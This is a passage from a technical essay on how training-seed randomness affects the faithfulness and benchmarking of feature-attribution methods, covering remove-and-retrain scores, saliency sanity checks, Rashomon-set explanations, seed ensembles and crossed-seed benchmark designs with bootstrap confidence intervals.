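Runs A and B create a harder problem of the same kind. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines a method as faithful with respect to a model, a family of interventions and a tolerance. The attribution scores must predict the effects of the interventions to within the tolerance, and training must have prepared the model for the altered inputs. Neither run's training data included an input with one feature deleted and the other intact, so the definition allows only interventions that change both features together. Changing both features from 2 to 0 lowers the output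 by 2 in either run. The scores from each of the three methods in the table add up to 2, so all three predict this drop, and even the swapped method counts as faithful to both models.

One can answer that the weights still differ, which will matter as soon as the two features take different values, for instance because a sensor breaks. One could also include deletions in training, but this changes the models. If training sets each feature to zero independently half the time, the best weights are $(\tfrac23,\tfrac23)$ for every seed, so there are no longer two different models to explain.

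### An average over models

Someone who publishes an attribution method expects others to use it on networks that don't exist yet. For that use, the better method is the one whose explanations are more faithful on average over a stated population of models, tasks and seeds. Ranking one method above another in a benchmark without naming a network is a claim about such an average.

One objection is that the average depends on which networks are included. Suppose one method gives faithful explanations for 90% of inputs to convolutional networks but only 30% of inputs to transformers, while another does so for 60% of inputs to both. The first method has the higher average only if more than half of the networks are convolutional. Differences this large are realistic, since integrated gradients did far better on ResNet50 than on SwinT in Cai and colleagues' test.

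A claim about faithfulness can answer the objection by stating which population of models it covers. A claim about all ResNet-50 networks that a given recipe can produce on ImageNet is clear, and other researchers can check it by training networks with new seeds. A claim about attribution methods in general has no such defined population. Hooker and colleagues' rankings also have a sampling problem, since they explained one network per dataset, and there is little direct evidence on whether rankings hold when the seed changes.

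A method can also have a high average and still fail badly on one network. If it describes nine networks correctly and gets the tenth completely wrong, its average is 90%, which does not help someone who uses the tenth. People who hold this position can accept that, because they are comparing procedures and a good procedure can still fail on some networks.

### A method and a model together

Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, argue for the remaining position, but about a related property, stability, by which they mean how little a network's attributions change as training continues. They trained three architectures, pretrained on ImageNet, to sort chest X-rays into five classes, first with the pretrained layers frozen and then with some unfrozen. They compared attributions from epoch 8, before the unfreezing, with those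 from epoch 19. They used only the 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly at both epochs, to keep changes in accuracy out of the comparison.

Both of their attribution methods are related to Grad-CAM. LayerCAM weights each position in a feature map by its own gradient, while Grad-CAM++ uses higher-order gradients to weight the maps. They measured stability mainly by overlap, the area highlighted at both epochs divided by the area highlighted at either, and also reported the correlation between the two maps.

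| Architecture | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

Measured by overlap, InceptionV3 is the most stable architecture with LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 is the most stable with Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting call this a complete reversal, which is too strong, because ResNet50V2 comes last with both methods. However, the order of the top two does depend on the method.

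For both methods, ranking the three architectures by correlation gives exactly the reverse of their order by overlap. One possible reason is that overlap counts every part of the map above a low threshold, a fifth of the normalised range, so broad maps overlap even if their peaks are in different places. Two unrelated maps that each highlighted 87% of the image would have an expected overlap of about 0.77. A claim about stability therefore needs to specify the measure as well as the model and method, much as Shanklin and colleagues found for faithfulness.

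The experiment varies the architecture and the method, but not the seed. Elangovan and Ting report statistically significant differences between architectures, but their sample consists of X-rays rather than training runs. A larger sample of X-rays would not show whether a second InceptionV3, trained from another seed, would also score highest with LayerCAM.

A stable map is also not necessarily faithful. Unfreezing the layers changes the network, so a changed map may reflect a real change in what the network uses. Elangovan and Ting acknowledge that their measures assess consistency, not clinical correctness, yet they recommend DenseNet201 for medical uses that depend on explanations because its overlap hardly differs between the two methods. By the same reasoning, the even-split method would look better than the exact one.

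Faithfulness probably also depends on both the method and the model. In Madsen and colleagues' results for SNLI, integrated gradients was the best method for RoBERTa but worse than random masking for the BiLSTM, so a single faithfulness score for integrated gradients would not describe how it did on either model.

Elangovan and Ting argue that there is no accepted way to choose the right attribution method for an architecture, so practitioners use ad hoc rules. This is their reply to the objection that one evaluation is enough if the practitioner chooses the right method. They want medical device makers to name the attribution method in regulatory submissions and to revalidate if they change it.

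Another objection is that "model" could mean an architecture or one trained network. If it means an architecture, the position is a claim about an average over seeds and differs from the previous position only in covering a narrower population. If it means a trained network, every retraining creates a new pair of method and model, and strictly speaking no benchmark result applies to it. In practice, though, results can still transfer to retrained copies if the seed's effect is small compared with the gap between methods.

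### Attributions that ignore the weights

All of these positions imply that a faithful method must respond to the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the parameter-randomisation test to check this. The test computes an attribution for a trained network, replaces some or all of the learned weights with random ones, and computes the attribution again. The randomisation either works down from the output layer to the input or affects one layer at a time. If the attribution stays the same after all the learned weights are replaced, it can't be describing what the network learned.

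Randomising the network's weights changed gradient and Grad-CAM maps but did not change guided backpropagation maps on any of the architectures and datasets, even when the whole network was randomised. Guided backpropagation maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. A researcher who retrained a network from a hundred seeds would find guided backpropagation very consistent because its maps depend little on the network's weights, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use them to debug the network.

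When Adebayo and colleagues randomised a model's layers, the maps from integrated gradients and input times gradient almost immediately lost all rank correlation with the originals if the scores kept their signs, but the correlation stayed high with absolute values. The outline of the bird in one photograph remained visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers.

Multiplying by the input explains much of this. In an image of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so input times gradient scores them zero whatever the weights are. If a fifth of the pixels are not black, a ranking by absolute score puts exactly those pixels first for almost any network. ROAR with a removal fraction of 20% would delete the same pixels for every seed, and even for an untrained network. Agreement between seeds can therefore come from the image rather than from anything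 the networks have in common.

The swapped method in the opening table passes the test because its attribution depends entirely on the weights, yet it is wrong every time. Failing the test is not always conclusive either, because the result depends on the data, as *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues. When an image contains one prominent object, the maps for a trained and a random network may both show it. The paper instead put two objects in each image, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one model to recognise the digit and another the shape. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps differed visibly from those for a random network.

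As in the case of runs A and B, the two models in that experiment use different parts of the same input, and the method correctly identifies both. But the models had different tasks, so the experiment doesn't show that guided backpropagation could distinguish two models trained on the same task with different seeds.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that results depend on how the randomisation works. In its image experiments, every method that does not modify the gradients was sensitive to the weights, which agrees with the original result for the plain gradient.

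Changing the training seed produces another trained network, so the attribution should change only to the extent that the new network uses different features. This differs from randomising the weights, which destroys what the network learned and should therefore change the attribution.

### Explaining a model and explaining the data

Suppose a hospital has a model that predicts a disease from gene activity. An engineer may ask which genes the model uses. A biologist may ask which genes carry information about the disease, and may see the model only as a tool for finding them. If the activity of two genes always rises and falls together and the model uses only one of them, the answer to the engineer should name only that gene, while the answer to the biologist should name both.

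Different versions of Shapley values suit these two purposes. Sarpong and Commey describe the interventional version as measuring how the prediction would change if a feature were set to its baseline value. The conditional version measures how the expected prediction changes once the feature's value is known, so a feature can get credit for what it reveals about others. Sarpong and Commey recommend the interventional version for debugging and the conditional version for measuring predictive importance in the observed data.

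Specialists disagree about which version should be the default. According to Sarpong and Commey, Janzing and colleagues favour the interventional version for almost every use, because the conditional version treats association as causation. Aas and colleagues prefer the conditional version for risk management. They object that forcing features to take new values tests the model on unrealistic inputs, which can give highly correlated features implausibly large scores.

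*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that the right version depends on the application. In a study of gene expression in blood cancer, the conditional version identified more of the true underlying variables. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023), which recounts that example, splits the Shapley value into a part due to the model and a part due to dependence between features. Reporting both parts would help both the engineer and the biologist. In run A, for example, the conditional version gives $x_2$ half of the credit, and that half comes entirely from its dependence on $x_1$.

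The even-split attribution $(1,1)$ is wrong about which feature run A uses, but it is a fair summary of which features predict the target. When a new seed gives a model that uses other features, someone explaining the model should expect the attributions to change. The same change is a reason to worry if the attributions are meant to explain the data, because the data stayed the same.

A method meant to explain a trained model can also end up describing the data instead. In *GANMEX*, Shih, Tien and Karnin (2021) explain why an image belongs to one class and not another by comparing it with a similar, realistic image of the other class. An image generator, trained using the classifier under study, makes the comparison image. When they trained the generator with a separate classifier instead, the comparison images looked similar, but the attributions hardly changed after they randomised the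 classifier under study. Those attributions described differences between the classes that the generator had learned from the data.

### What a remove-and-retrain score supports

Hooker and colleagues present ROAR as a test of how well a method estimates a feature's influence on a model's prediction. But they summarise their main result by saying that the basic methods do no better than random "at finding the core set of informative features", which could equally be a claim about the data. They connect the two claims by arguing that if accuracy falls after retraining, the explained model very likely used the deleted pixels too.

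That inference is safe only if the explained model uses most of the informative features. An accurate model must use some of them, but when features are redundant, it may not use most of them.

A faithful attribution can score badly in ROAR if the explained model has learned nothing useful. In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. These networks did no better than chance on test images. Suppose we used one of them as the explained model in ROAR and trained the evaluator models on the correct labels. A perfectly faithful attribution would identify the pixels the network used to memorise its labels. Deleting those pixels might hardly affect the evaluator models, and the attribution would then score badly.

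Shih and colleagues also say that an inference-time removal test measures a particular model, while ROAR is more an indicator of how well a method identifies the key features of the dataset. They report both tests on handwritten digits for the same ten combinations of attribution method and baseline. Integrated gradients with the generated baseline images ranked first on the inference-time test and sixth on ROAR. Occlusion with the same images ranked fourth on the inference-time test and first on ROAR. The two rankings correlate at only 0.43.

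The disagreement is only weak evidence that the tests measure different things. The inference-time test inverted pixel values while ROAR removed pixels, and the inference-time score covered only the first 100 pixels. Shih and colleagues also report no uncertainty for either score, so some of the difference could be noise.

An ordinary ROAR score measures how much a new network can still learn about the labels after a method, applied to one trained network, has chosen which features to delete. It does not directly support a ranking of methods by faithfulness. Explaining more networks would average retrained accuracy over seeds, but this would still not be an average of $F$. Song and colleagues proved that a ROAR score can improve while the attribution loses information about the model, and their theorem also applies to the average.

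Remove-and-retrain may be the right test for a biologist. If no new model can predict the disease without a method's top-ranked genes, the method has found genes that matter, regardless of which ones the original model used.

### Choosing a method before testing it

The engineer still has to pick a method. If faithfulness belongs only to one explanation of one model, a published ranking does not establish which method is faithful for the engineer's network, and it is hard to see what else could guide the choice.

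An average can guide the choice of method but doesn't guarantee the result for a particular network. If the average gap between two methods equals $\sigma_v$, the standard deviation of the seed's separate effect on each method, then the method with the better average is better for 76% of networks, by the same calculation as for ranking reversals. This makes it reasonable to try that method first, but the engineer still has good reason to test it. The calculation also assumes that the engineer's network comes from the population that was averaged, which may not be true if its architecture or dataset is different.

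After that, the engineer can compute attributions with two or three of the leading methods and check them on the actual network. An inference-time removal test needs no retraining, so it takes less compute than ROAR, and it uses the network being explained. Its main weakness is that removing features produces unfamiliar inputs, the problem that led Hooker and colleagues to retrain. Hase and colleagues' remedy is to train on inputs with missing features, but this requires being able to retrain the network before using it. An auditor who retrained a finished network would have a different network to explain.

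## Attributions for a set of models instead of one

A researcher who trains the same model from several seeds gets several attributions for one prediction. The researcher can report what these attributions have in common, or how widely they vary, instead of choosing one.

### Keeping only what every good model agrees on

Laberge and colleagues report a statement about feature importance only if it holds for every model in the Rashomon set, which for them means every model whose training loss is below a chosen limit. For a given prediction, they proceed as follows:

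1. Check that all the models put the prediction on the same side of the average prediction. If some put it above and others below, there is no common result to explain.
2. Keep the features whose attribution has the same sign in every model.
3. For each pair of remaining features, record that one matters more only if its score is at least as large, ignoring sign, in every model.

The result is a partial order, a ranking that can leave some pairs of features unranked. Suppose three models give the same prediction, with these attributions:

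| Model | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Q | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| R | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Average | 5.67 | 5 | 1.33 |

Features 1 and 2 both score higher than feature 3 in all three models, so both rank above it. The order of features 1 and 2 varies between models, so that pair stays unranked. Averaging the scores would put feature 1 first, while averaging the ranks would put feature 2 first, because it scores highest in two of the three models.

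If a fourth model had the attribution $(9,4,-1)$, the sign of feature 3 would no longer be the same across models. Feature 3 would then drop out, and no comparisons would remain. Features 1 and 2 would still raise the prediction in all four models.

Laberge and colleagues prove that when all models in the set agree on which of two features is more important, the averaged scores and the averaged ranks give the same order, provided that all the averaged models belong to the set. The partial order is therefore always consistent with those rankings, but it ranks fewer pairs of features.

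Requiring unanimity means rejecting a statement that fails for one model, even if it holds for 999 others. Laberge and colleagues reply that the one model is also a good one, and that unanimity guarantees a consistent order. A majority vote can produce a cycle. For example, if three models give the attributions $(3,2,1)$, $(1,3,2)$ and $(2,1,3)$, feature 1 ranks above feature 2 in two of them, feature 2 above feature 3 in two, and feature 3 above feature 1 in two.

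When features are redundant, good models may agree on very little about their attributions. In the earlier linear example, two features have a correlation of 0.99 and the target is their average. At an input where both features equal 1, good models disagree about the order of the two attributions at any tolerance above zero. Once the tolerance exceeds about 0.005 in mean squared error, they also disagree about the signs.

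#### An experiment on income

In one experiment, Laberge and colleagues used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They trained 1,000 decision trees and considered every random forest that averages at least 798 of them. They chose 798 so that no such forest could misclassify more than 17% of the test data, about 3 percentage points above the lowest error.

There are too many of these forests to list, but the range of their attributions can be computed without listing them. A forest's SHAP attribution is the average of its trees' attributions, so the lowest score that any of the forests can give a feature is the average of the 798 lowest tree scores, and the highest is the average of the 798 highest.

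About 54% of the statements that a single model would support held for the whole set of models. For one person, whose predicted probability of a high income ranged from 0.76 to 0.86, every forest ranked education first and being married second. Age, occupation and working hours came next, but the forests disagreed on their order. For another person, near the decision boundary, self-employment lowered the prediction on average, but some forests gave it a positive score, so the explanation omitted it.

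The 54% probably overstates how much separately trained forests would agree. Any two of these forests share at least 596 trees, which limits how much their attributions can differ. In another experiment, on house prices, Laberge and colleagues kept only one feature from each highly correlated pair because they suspected correlated features would increase disagreement. That may be sensible modelling, but it removes much of the redundancy that lets attributions vary with the seed.

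### Averages and distributions over seeds

Laberge and colleagues describe two earlier proposals that always produce a complete ranking. Shaikhina and colleagues explain the average of several models and report how much each feature's score varies across the models. Schulz and colleagues average the features' ranks and report how consistent the ranks are.

For SHAP and integrated gradients, the average attribution is also the exact attribution of an averaged model. If $h_1,\dots,h_M$ are the models and $\phi$ is the attribution method, then

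$$\phi\Big(\frac1M\sum_{k=1}^M h_k,\;x\Big)=\frac1M\sum_{k=1}^M\phi(h_k,x).$$

Averaging runs A and B from the two-weight example gives a model with weights $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. At $z=2$ its attribution is $(1,1)$, which is correct for the averaged model but for neither run. The equation fails for methods that square their scores, such as SmoothGrad-Squared.

Averages can also show differences that the data do not support. Laberge and colleagues trained five small networks on artificial data in which features $x_1$ and $x_2$ played identical roles. The averaged model gave $x_2$ a score of 4.65 and $x_1$ a score of 3.90, and the averaged ranks also put $x_2$ first. One network, which had the second-lowest test error of the five, ranked $x_1$ above $x_2$. The scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ varied more than those of the other features, yet both ranked above $x_3$ in all five networks, so a feature's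 variance is a poor guide to which comparisons are reliable.

Plotting the whole distribution of each feature's scores keeps some of the information that averaging loses. Bogaert and colleagues, who fine-tuned 200 language models, recommend box plots of this kind for single texts. Suppose half of all seeds produce run A and half produce run B. At $z=2$, a plot for $x_1$ would show half of the scores at 2, half at 0, and none at the average of 1. The plot for $x_2$ would look the same, and neither plot would show that each model uses one feature or the other. Plotting the two scores against each other would show this.

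### Ensembles that make the decision themselves

If people use the whole ensemble, an average attribution describes the predictor they use. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, propose ensembles that can decline to answer. They train $n$ models from different seeds and let each vote for a class. The ensemble abstains if a statistical test cannot rule out chance as the reason for the winner's lead over the runner-up.

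At a significance level of 5%, ten models choosing between two classes must split at least 9 to 1 for the ensemble to return a class. Five models are too few, because even a unanimous vote has a p-value of 0.0625, and the five-model ensembles abstained on every input. Black and colleagues prove that, for any input, the ensemble has at most a 5% chance of returning a class other than the one that models trained with this recipe most often choose.

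They tested the idea on seven datasets. On German Credit, a small set of loan applications, 24 single models were not unanimous on 57% of the test cases. On the other six datasets, the figure was 4 to 10%. Selective ensembles of ten models did not contradict one another on any dataset, but they abstained on 29% of cases for German Credit and 3 to 6% for the others.

Black and colleagues also compared gradient attributions from single models. The table gives the average overlap in the five highest-scoring features for four of the datasets.

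| Dataset | Same input, models from different seeds | Same model, different inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 83% | 46% |
| Taiwanese Credit | 76% | 55% |
| German Credit | 27% | 20% |
| Seizure (medical diagnosis) | 12% | 14% |

The last column is a useful baseline because some features score highly for almost every input. On Seizure, attributions from two models for the same input agreed no more than attributions from one model for different inputs.

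Ensembling roughly doubled the agreement on key measures, on average. The guarantee covers only predictions, so this is an experimental result. It is also what simple averaging would produce. If single models' attributions have a correlation of $r$, and their differences are independent noise, then two separate ensembles of $n$ models have a correlation of

$$\frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

With $r=0.25$ and $n=15$, this is 0.83. The same increase would occur for an unfaithful attribution method, so it says little about faithfulness.

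The explanation also doesn't quite match the decision. Black and colleagues average the models' gradients towards the majority class, which explains an average score, but the ensemble decides by vote. If three models' probabilities for a class are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, the average favours that class, but two of the three models vote against it. The averaged gradients also don't explain why an ensemble abstains.

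An ordinary ensemble doesn't fully remove the effect of the seed. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) points out that the members are a random sample, so a second ensemble trained the same way can make different predictions. *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* (2026) notes that the models in a Rashomon set may instead give nearly identical predictions, in which case averaging them adds computation for no benefit.

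### Variable importance over all good models

Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, want to know how important a variable is to the process that produced the data. They measure importance over a whole dataset instead of for one prediction, as follows:

1. Create a new dataset of the same size by drawing rows from the original at random, with replacement.
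2. Find every model in the Rashomon set for the new dataset.
3. Compute the variable's importance in each of these models.
4. Repeat this for many resampled datasets and average the resulting distributions.

Let $\mathcal R_b$ be the Rashomon set for resampled dataset $b$, and let $\phi_j(f)$ be the importance of variable $j$ to model $f$. With $B$ resampled datasets, the estimated distribution is

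$$\widehat{\mathrm{RID}}_j(k)=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{\big|\{f\in\mathcal R_b:\phi_j(f)\le k\}\big|}{|\mathcal R_b|}.$$

Each fraction is the share of good models in which the variable's importance is at most $k$. Every dataset has equal weight, however many good models it has.

The resampling matters because a Rashomon set can change a lot with the data. In an artificial example with 124 rows, Donnelly and colleagues found sets of as few as ten models and as many as more than ten thousand. For one resampled dataset, a variable's importance ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 across the good models, which suggests that a model can be good without using it. For another, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, which suggests that every good model relies on it.

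The training seed plays no role when a program can list every good model, as it can for sparse decision trees. Nobody can list every good neural network, so the method does not apply to the image and text classifiers that researchers usually test with ROAR.

In simulations with a known answer, the method's intervals contained the true importance in 95% of checks on new data. Each competing method almost always missed it for at least one variable. Donnelly and colleagues then looked for genes linked to high HIV activity in 14,614 cells from two donors. LINC00486, a little-studied gene, ranked highest, with a 78% probability of having importance above zero. The range of importance over good models would have been inconclusive on its own, because it included zero in 96% of the resampled datasets.

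They used 738 resampled datasets, enough to estimate such a probability to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. That margin covers only the error from using a limited number of resamples. Resampling cells from two donors can't show how much the result would change with other donors.

The method's theoretical link to the true process also assumes, roughly, that models with nearly the right loss have nearly the right variable importance. This assumption fails when features are exact copies of each other. If only $x_1$ produced the target in the two-weight example, run B would ignore $x_1$ and still have zero loss.

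### Narrowing the set during training

A different training recipe might leave less disagreement to report. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, from August 2026, describes Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters, and claims that its recipe constrains the Rashomon set. Before training, the developers at Guide Labs compiled a library of more than 33,000 concepts, such as topics and writing styles, and labelled the training text with them. The architecture then splits the model's score for each output token $y$ into contributions from concepts:

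$$\ell_y=\sum_c\phi_c(y)+\rho(y),$$

where $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$ and $\rho(y)$ is whatever the concepts leave unexplained. Training also masks tokens at random, so a masked token is a familiar input when someone later uses it to measure a word's importance.

Under this recipe, every run would use the same concept library, method of computing contributions and stand-in for a missing word. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* acknowledges that the parameters would still differ between runs. A shared library does avoid a problem with sparse autoencoders, which extract features from a finished network's activations. The paper cites evidence that they find different features when their own seed changes.

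Steerling-8B shows that developers can build an exact decomposition into a language model of its size. A measure of how much of the model's output comes through concepts rose from 0.85 after the first stage of training to 0.89 after the last. The final model averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, compared with 27.9% to 55.4% for five open models of similar size.

These results don't show that two runs would give similar attributions. Two models could both give a word a score of 4, but one might get 3 from "sports" and 1 from "politics" while the other gets 1 from "sports" and 3 from "politics". Runs A and B share a fixed list of features, a baseline of zero and an exact decomposition, yet all the credit goes to different features in each run. According to the paper, a variable labelled "sports" might also encode gender, so variables with the same label could still differ between models.

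Masking seems more promising than a fixed concept library for reducing disagreement. In the two-weight example, training with random deletions led every seed to the same weights, $(\tfrac23,\tfrac23)$. To test whether masking has a similar effect on a large language model, researchers would have to train the model at least twice and compare the attributions.

### Whether the result describes the model in use

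The main objection to averaging attributions across models is that the average may describe none of them, as with runs A and B. If one treats faithfulness as a property of one explanation of one model, an average over other models is faithful to the deployed model only if it happens to match it.

The objection applies only partly to statements that hold for every model in the set, because they also hold for the deployed model if it belongs to the set. But these statements may not include the one a lender needs to explain a refusal. For runs A and B, they would not identify which feature mattered more.

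Agreement across all the models also doesn't correct the attribution method's mistakes. Guided backpropagation gives similar maps for almost any weights, so its attributions could pass a consensus test without describing any of the models well. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) notes that established faithfulness measures typically need known answers, artificial data or a single model, which makes the attributions hard to check.

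Sometimes the deployed model is outside the set. Laberge and colleagues fitted regression models to scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether people who have been arrested will reoffend. They compared a 22-year-old Black man with a 54-year-old white man who had a longer record but a lower score. In the best-fitting model, race contributed to the younger man's higher score. Among the models with a loss at most 2% higher, some gave race a negative contribution, but age contributed to his higher score in all of them. COMPAS uses 137 factors and these models used only seven features, so the agreement about age may not extend to COMPAS. Laberge and colleagues warn against treating the results as facts about COMPAS.

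The objection matters much less when the goal is to learn about the data. A biologist looking for genes linked to a disease doesn't need the average attributions to match any particular model. Relying on one model is the greater risk here, because researchers who use different models can draw different conclusions from the same data, as *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) argues.

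The biologist still has to decide which models to include. An average over seeds covers only the good models that the training recipe can produce. Donnelly and colleagues include every good model, but they can do this only for model classes simple enough to search completely.

Averaging can also improve a ROAR score without making the explanation more faithful to any of the models. In the earlier data with two copies of the label and a coin flip, one seed might produce the model $f=x_1$ and another $f=x_2$. When ROAR deletes two features, the exact attribution for either model leaves retrained accuracy at 75% on average, as before. The average of the two attributions, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0)$, lowers it to 50%, although it is wrong about both models.

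## Benchmark designs that account for training randomness

Hooker and colleagues trained 2,700 evaluator models on 540 altered datasets, but all of them depended on only three explained models. Researchers could learn more from far fewer runs by spreading them over several explained models for each dataset.

### A crossed-seed protocol

In a crossed design, every attribution method explains the same set of trained models. For a remove-and-retrain benchmark, it could work as follows:

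1. Choose the training recipe, the seeds and each method's settings before computing any scores, and report the results for every seed. If some runs might fail to train, set the minimum accuracy for inclusion in advance too.
2. Train $S$ explained models that differ only in their seed.
3. Run every attribution method on every explained model. As controls, delete random rectangles as well as random pixels, because compact deletions lower retrained accuracy whatever the explained model does.
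4. Train $R$ evaluator models on each altered dataset, using the same $R$ seeds for every method.
5. For each explained model, average each method's $R$ scores and subtract one method's average from another's. This gives $S$ paired differences for each pair of methods.
6. Use the scatter of these differences to calculate a confidence interval for the average gap, and report how each method's rank varies between explained models.

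Suppose three methods explain five models and get these retrained accuracies, where lower is better:

| Explained model | Method A (%) | Method B (%) | Method C (%) | B minus A (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 44 | 49 | 4 |
| 2 | 47 | 50 | 48 | 3 |
| 3 | 38 | 37 | 45 | −1 |
| 4 | 46 | 51 | 52 | 5 |
| 5 | 44 | 48 | 50 | 4 |
| Mean | 43 | 46 | 48.8 | 3 |

The paired differences between A and B have a standard error of 1.05 points, so the 95% interval for the average gap runs from 0.1 to 5.9. Ignoring the pairing would give an interval from −4.1 to 10.1. Pairing helps because both methods tend to score high on the same explained models, and subtraction removes this shared variation.

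A method with a clearly better average than another can still rank below it on some models. Method A ranks first on four of the five models and second on the fifth, where B ranks first. On the other four, B ranks second three times and third once.

Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between raters, can summarise how reliable such rankings are. Each explained model counts as a rater that ranks the methods, and

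$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

Here $D_o$ is the average squared difference between the ranks that two explained models give the same method, and $D_e$ is the average squared difference between any two ranks in the whole table. Identical rankings give an alpha of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives about 0. In the example, $D_o=0.6$ and $D_e=1.43$, so alpha is 0.58. If only A and C were compared, alpha would be 1, because A ranks above C on every model.

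A high alpha means that the ranking is repeatable, but the ranking can still be wrong. For example, a benchmark that always favours smooth attribution maps can rank the methods in the same wrong order for every seed.

Using the same evaluator seeds for every method probably won't cancel much retraining noise, but it takes no extra compute and stops anyone from choosing a favorable seed for one method.

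### Resampling seeds and test examples together

The test images are also a sample, so a confidence interval should account for variation in both images and seeds. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) developed the Multi-Bootstrap to do this. They pretrained the language model BERT 25 times with different initial weights and data orders, to separate facts about one released model from facts about the procedure that produced it.

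A bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary in new samples by drawing repeatedly from the existing one. The Multi-Bootstrap does this for seeds and test examples at once:

1. Draw $n_s$ seeds at random from the $n_s$ available, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Draw $n_x$ test examples from the $n_x$ available in the same way.
3. Average the score over all combinations of the drawn seeds and examples.
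4. Repeat this many times and use the spread of the averages as the uncertainty of the original average.

If $\ell(x,y,f_s)$ is the score of the model from seed $s$ on example $(x,y)$, and stars mark the drawn seeds and examples, each repetition computes

$$\hat\theta^*=\frac{1}{n_s}\sum_{j=1}^{n_s}\frac{1}{n_x}\sum_{i=1}^{n_x}\ell\big(X_i^*,Y_i^*,f_{S_j^*}\big).$$

When two procedures start from the same pretrained models, the bootstrap uses the same drawn seeds for both, which preserves the pairing. When they have separate models, the bootstrap draws their seeds independently. In either case, it uses the same test examples for both procedures.

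Sellam and colleagues tested the method on gender bias in models that work out which person a pronoun refers to. They measured bias as the correlation, across 60 occupations, between a model's bias for each occupation and that occupation's real gender balance. This correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the pretraining seed. To reduce it, they continued pretraining each of the 25 models on text with randomly swapped gendered pronouns. The average correlation fell from 0.423 to 0.261, and the paired bootstrap gave a p-value of 0.001.

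They then trained 25 more models from scratch on the swapped text and compared them with the models that had received only the extra pretraining. The average correlation was 0.192 for the new models and 0.256 for the others. Whether this difference looked convincing depended on what the bootstrap redrew:

| What the bootstrap redrew | p-value |
|---|---|
| Seeds only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
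| Seeds and occupations | 0.132 |

The evidence of an improvement was weak with both sources of uncertainty included, but an analyst who treated the 60 occupations as fixed would have called it strong.

The paired version fits ROAR well. Each draw would select explained models and test images, keeping all the methods' scores for a selected model together. When a seed has repeated runs, Sellam and colleagues average them in every draw, so a ROAR analysis would average the scores of the evaluator models that belong to each explained model. Ranking the methods again in every draw would also give an interval for each method's rank.

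The bootstrap's guarantee applies only when there are many seeds and many test examples, and here there are only five explained models. For the five differences between methods A and B, a bootstrap over models has a standard error of 0.94 points. An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the mean difference runs from 1.2 to 4.8, much narrower than the t-interval of 0.1 to 5.9. The t-interval is safer with so few models, although it assumes that the differences are roughly normal.

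### Which sources of randomness to vary

*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) recommends varying as many sources of randomness as possible, including the initial weights, random changes to the training examples, the split between training and test data, and the search for hyperparameters such as the learning rate. Researchers often vary only the initial weights, but the paper argues that other sources can cause more variation.

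Varying more sources of randomness between runs makes individual scores more scattered but can make their average more accurate. Suppose the choice of data split shifts scores with a standard deviation of 1 point. If ten runs use the same split, they share the same shift, and their average is still off by about 1 point. Using a new split for each run reduces that error to about 0.3 points. Hooker and colleagues used a single checkpoint per dataset, so their runs on each dataset shared a source of error in the same way.

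An ideal comparison would also tune the hyperparameters again for every run, which takes a lot of compute. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports that tuning them once and varying the other sources of variation comes closer to this ideal with about 1/51 of the compute.

Tuning matters in ROAR because the best learning rate for one method's altered images may not suit another's. A compromise that keeps compute manageable would be to draw a few learning rates from a sensible range and use the same ones for every method.

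The paper also recommends against choosing between two algorithms by their averages alone. Under its criterion, one algorithm is better only if it is likely enough to win in a single run. Method A beat method B on four of the five explained models (80%), but this is weak evidence because the 95% interval for the true probability runs from about 28% to 99%.

Finally, it recommends replacing the fixed test set with resampling. Out-of-bootstrap testing draws a training set with replacement from all the data and tests on the examples left over, about 37% of the total. In a ROAR experiment, every draw would require a new explained model, new attributions and new evaluator models. The results would then reflect variation in the training data as well as the seed. To isolate the effect of the seed, a researcher should keep the training data fixed.

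### The cost of a small benchmark

A small crossed benchmark might compare four methods at three removal fractions, with five explained models and two evaluator models for each altered dataset. It needs these training runs:

- 5 for the explained models
- 120 for the evaluator models of the four methods ($4\times3\times5\times2$)
- 60 for the controls, with ten runs at each removal fraction for random pixels and ten for random rectangles

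The total of 185 is about 7% of the number of evaluator models in the original benchmark. Much of the reduction comes from testing fewer methods and using one dataset instead of three.

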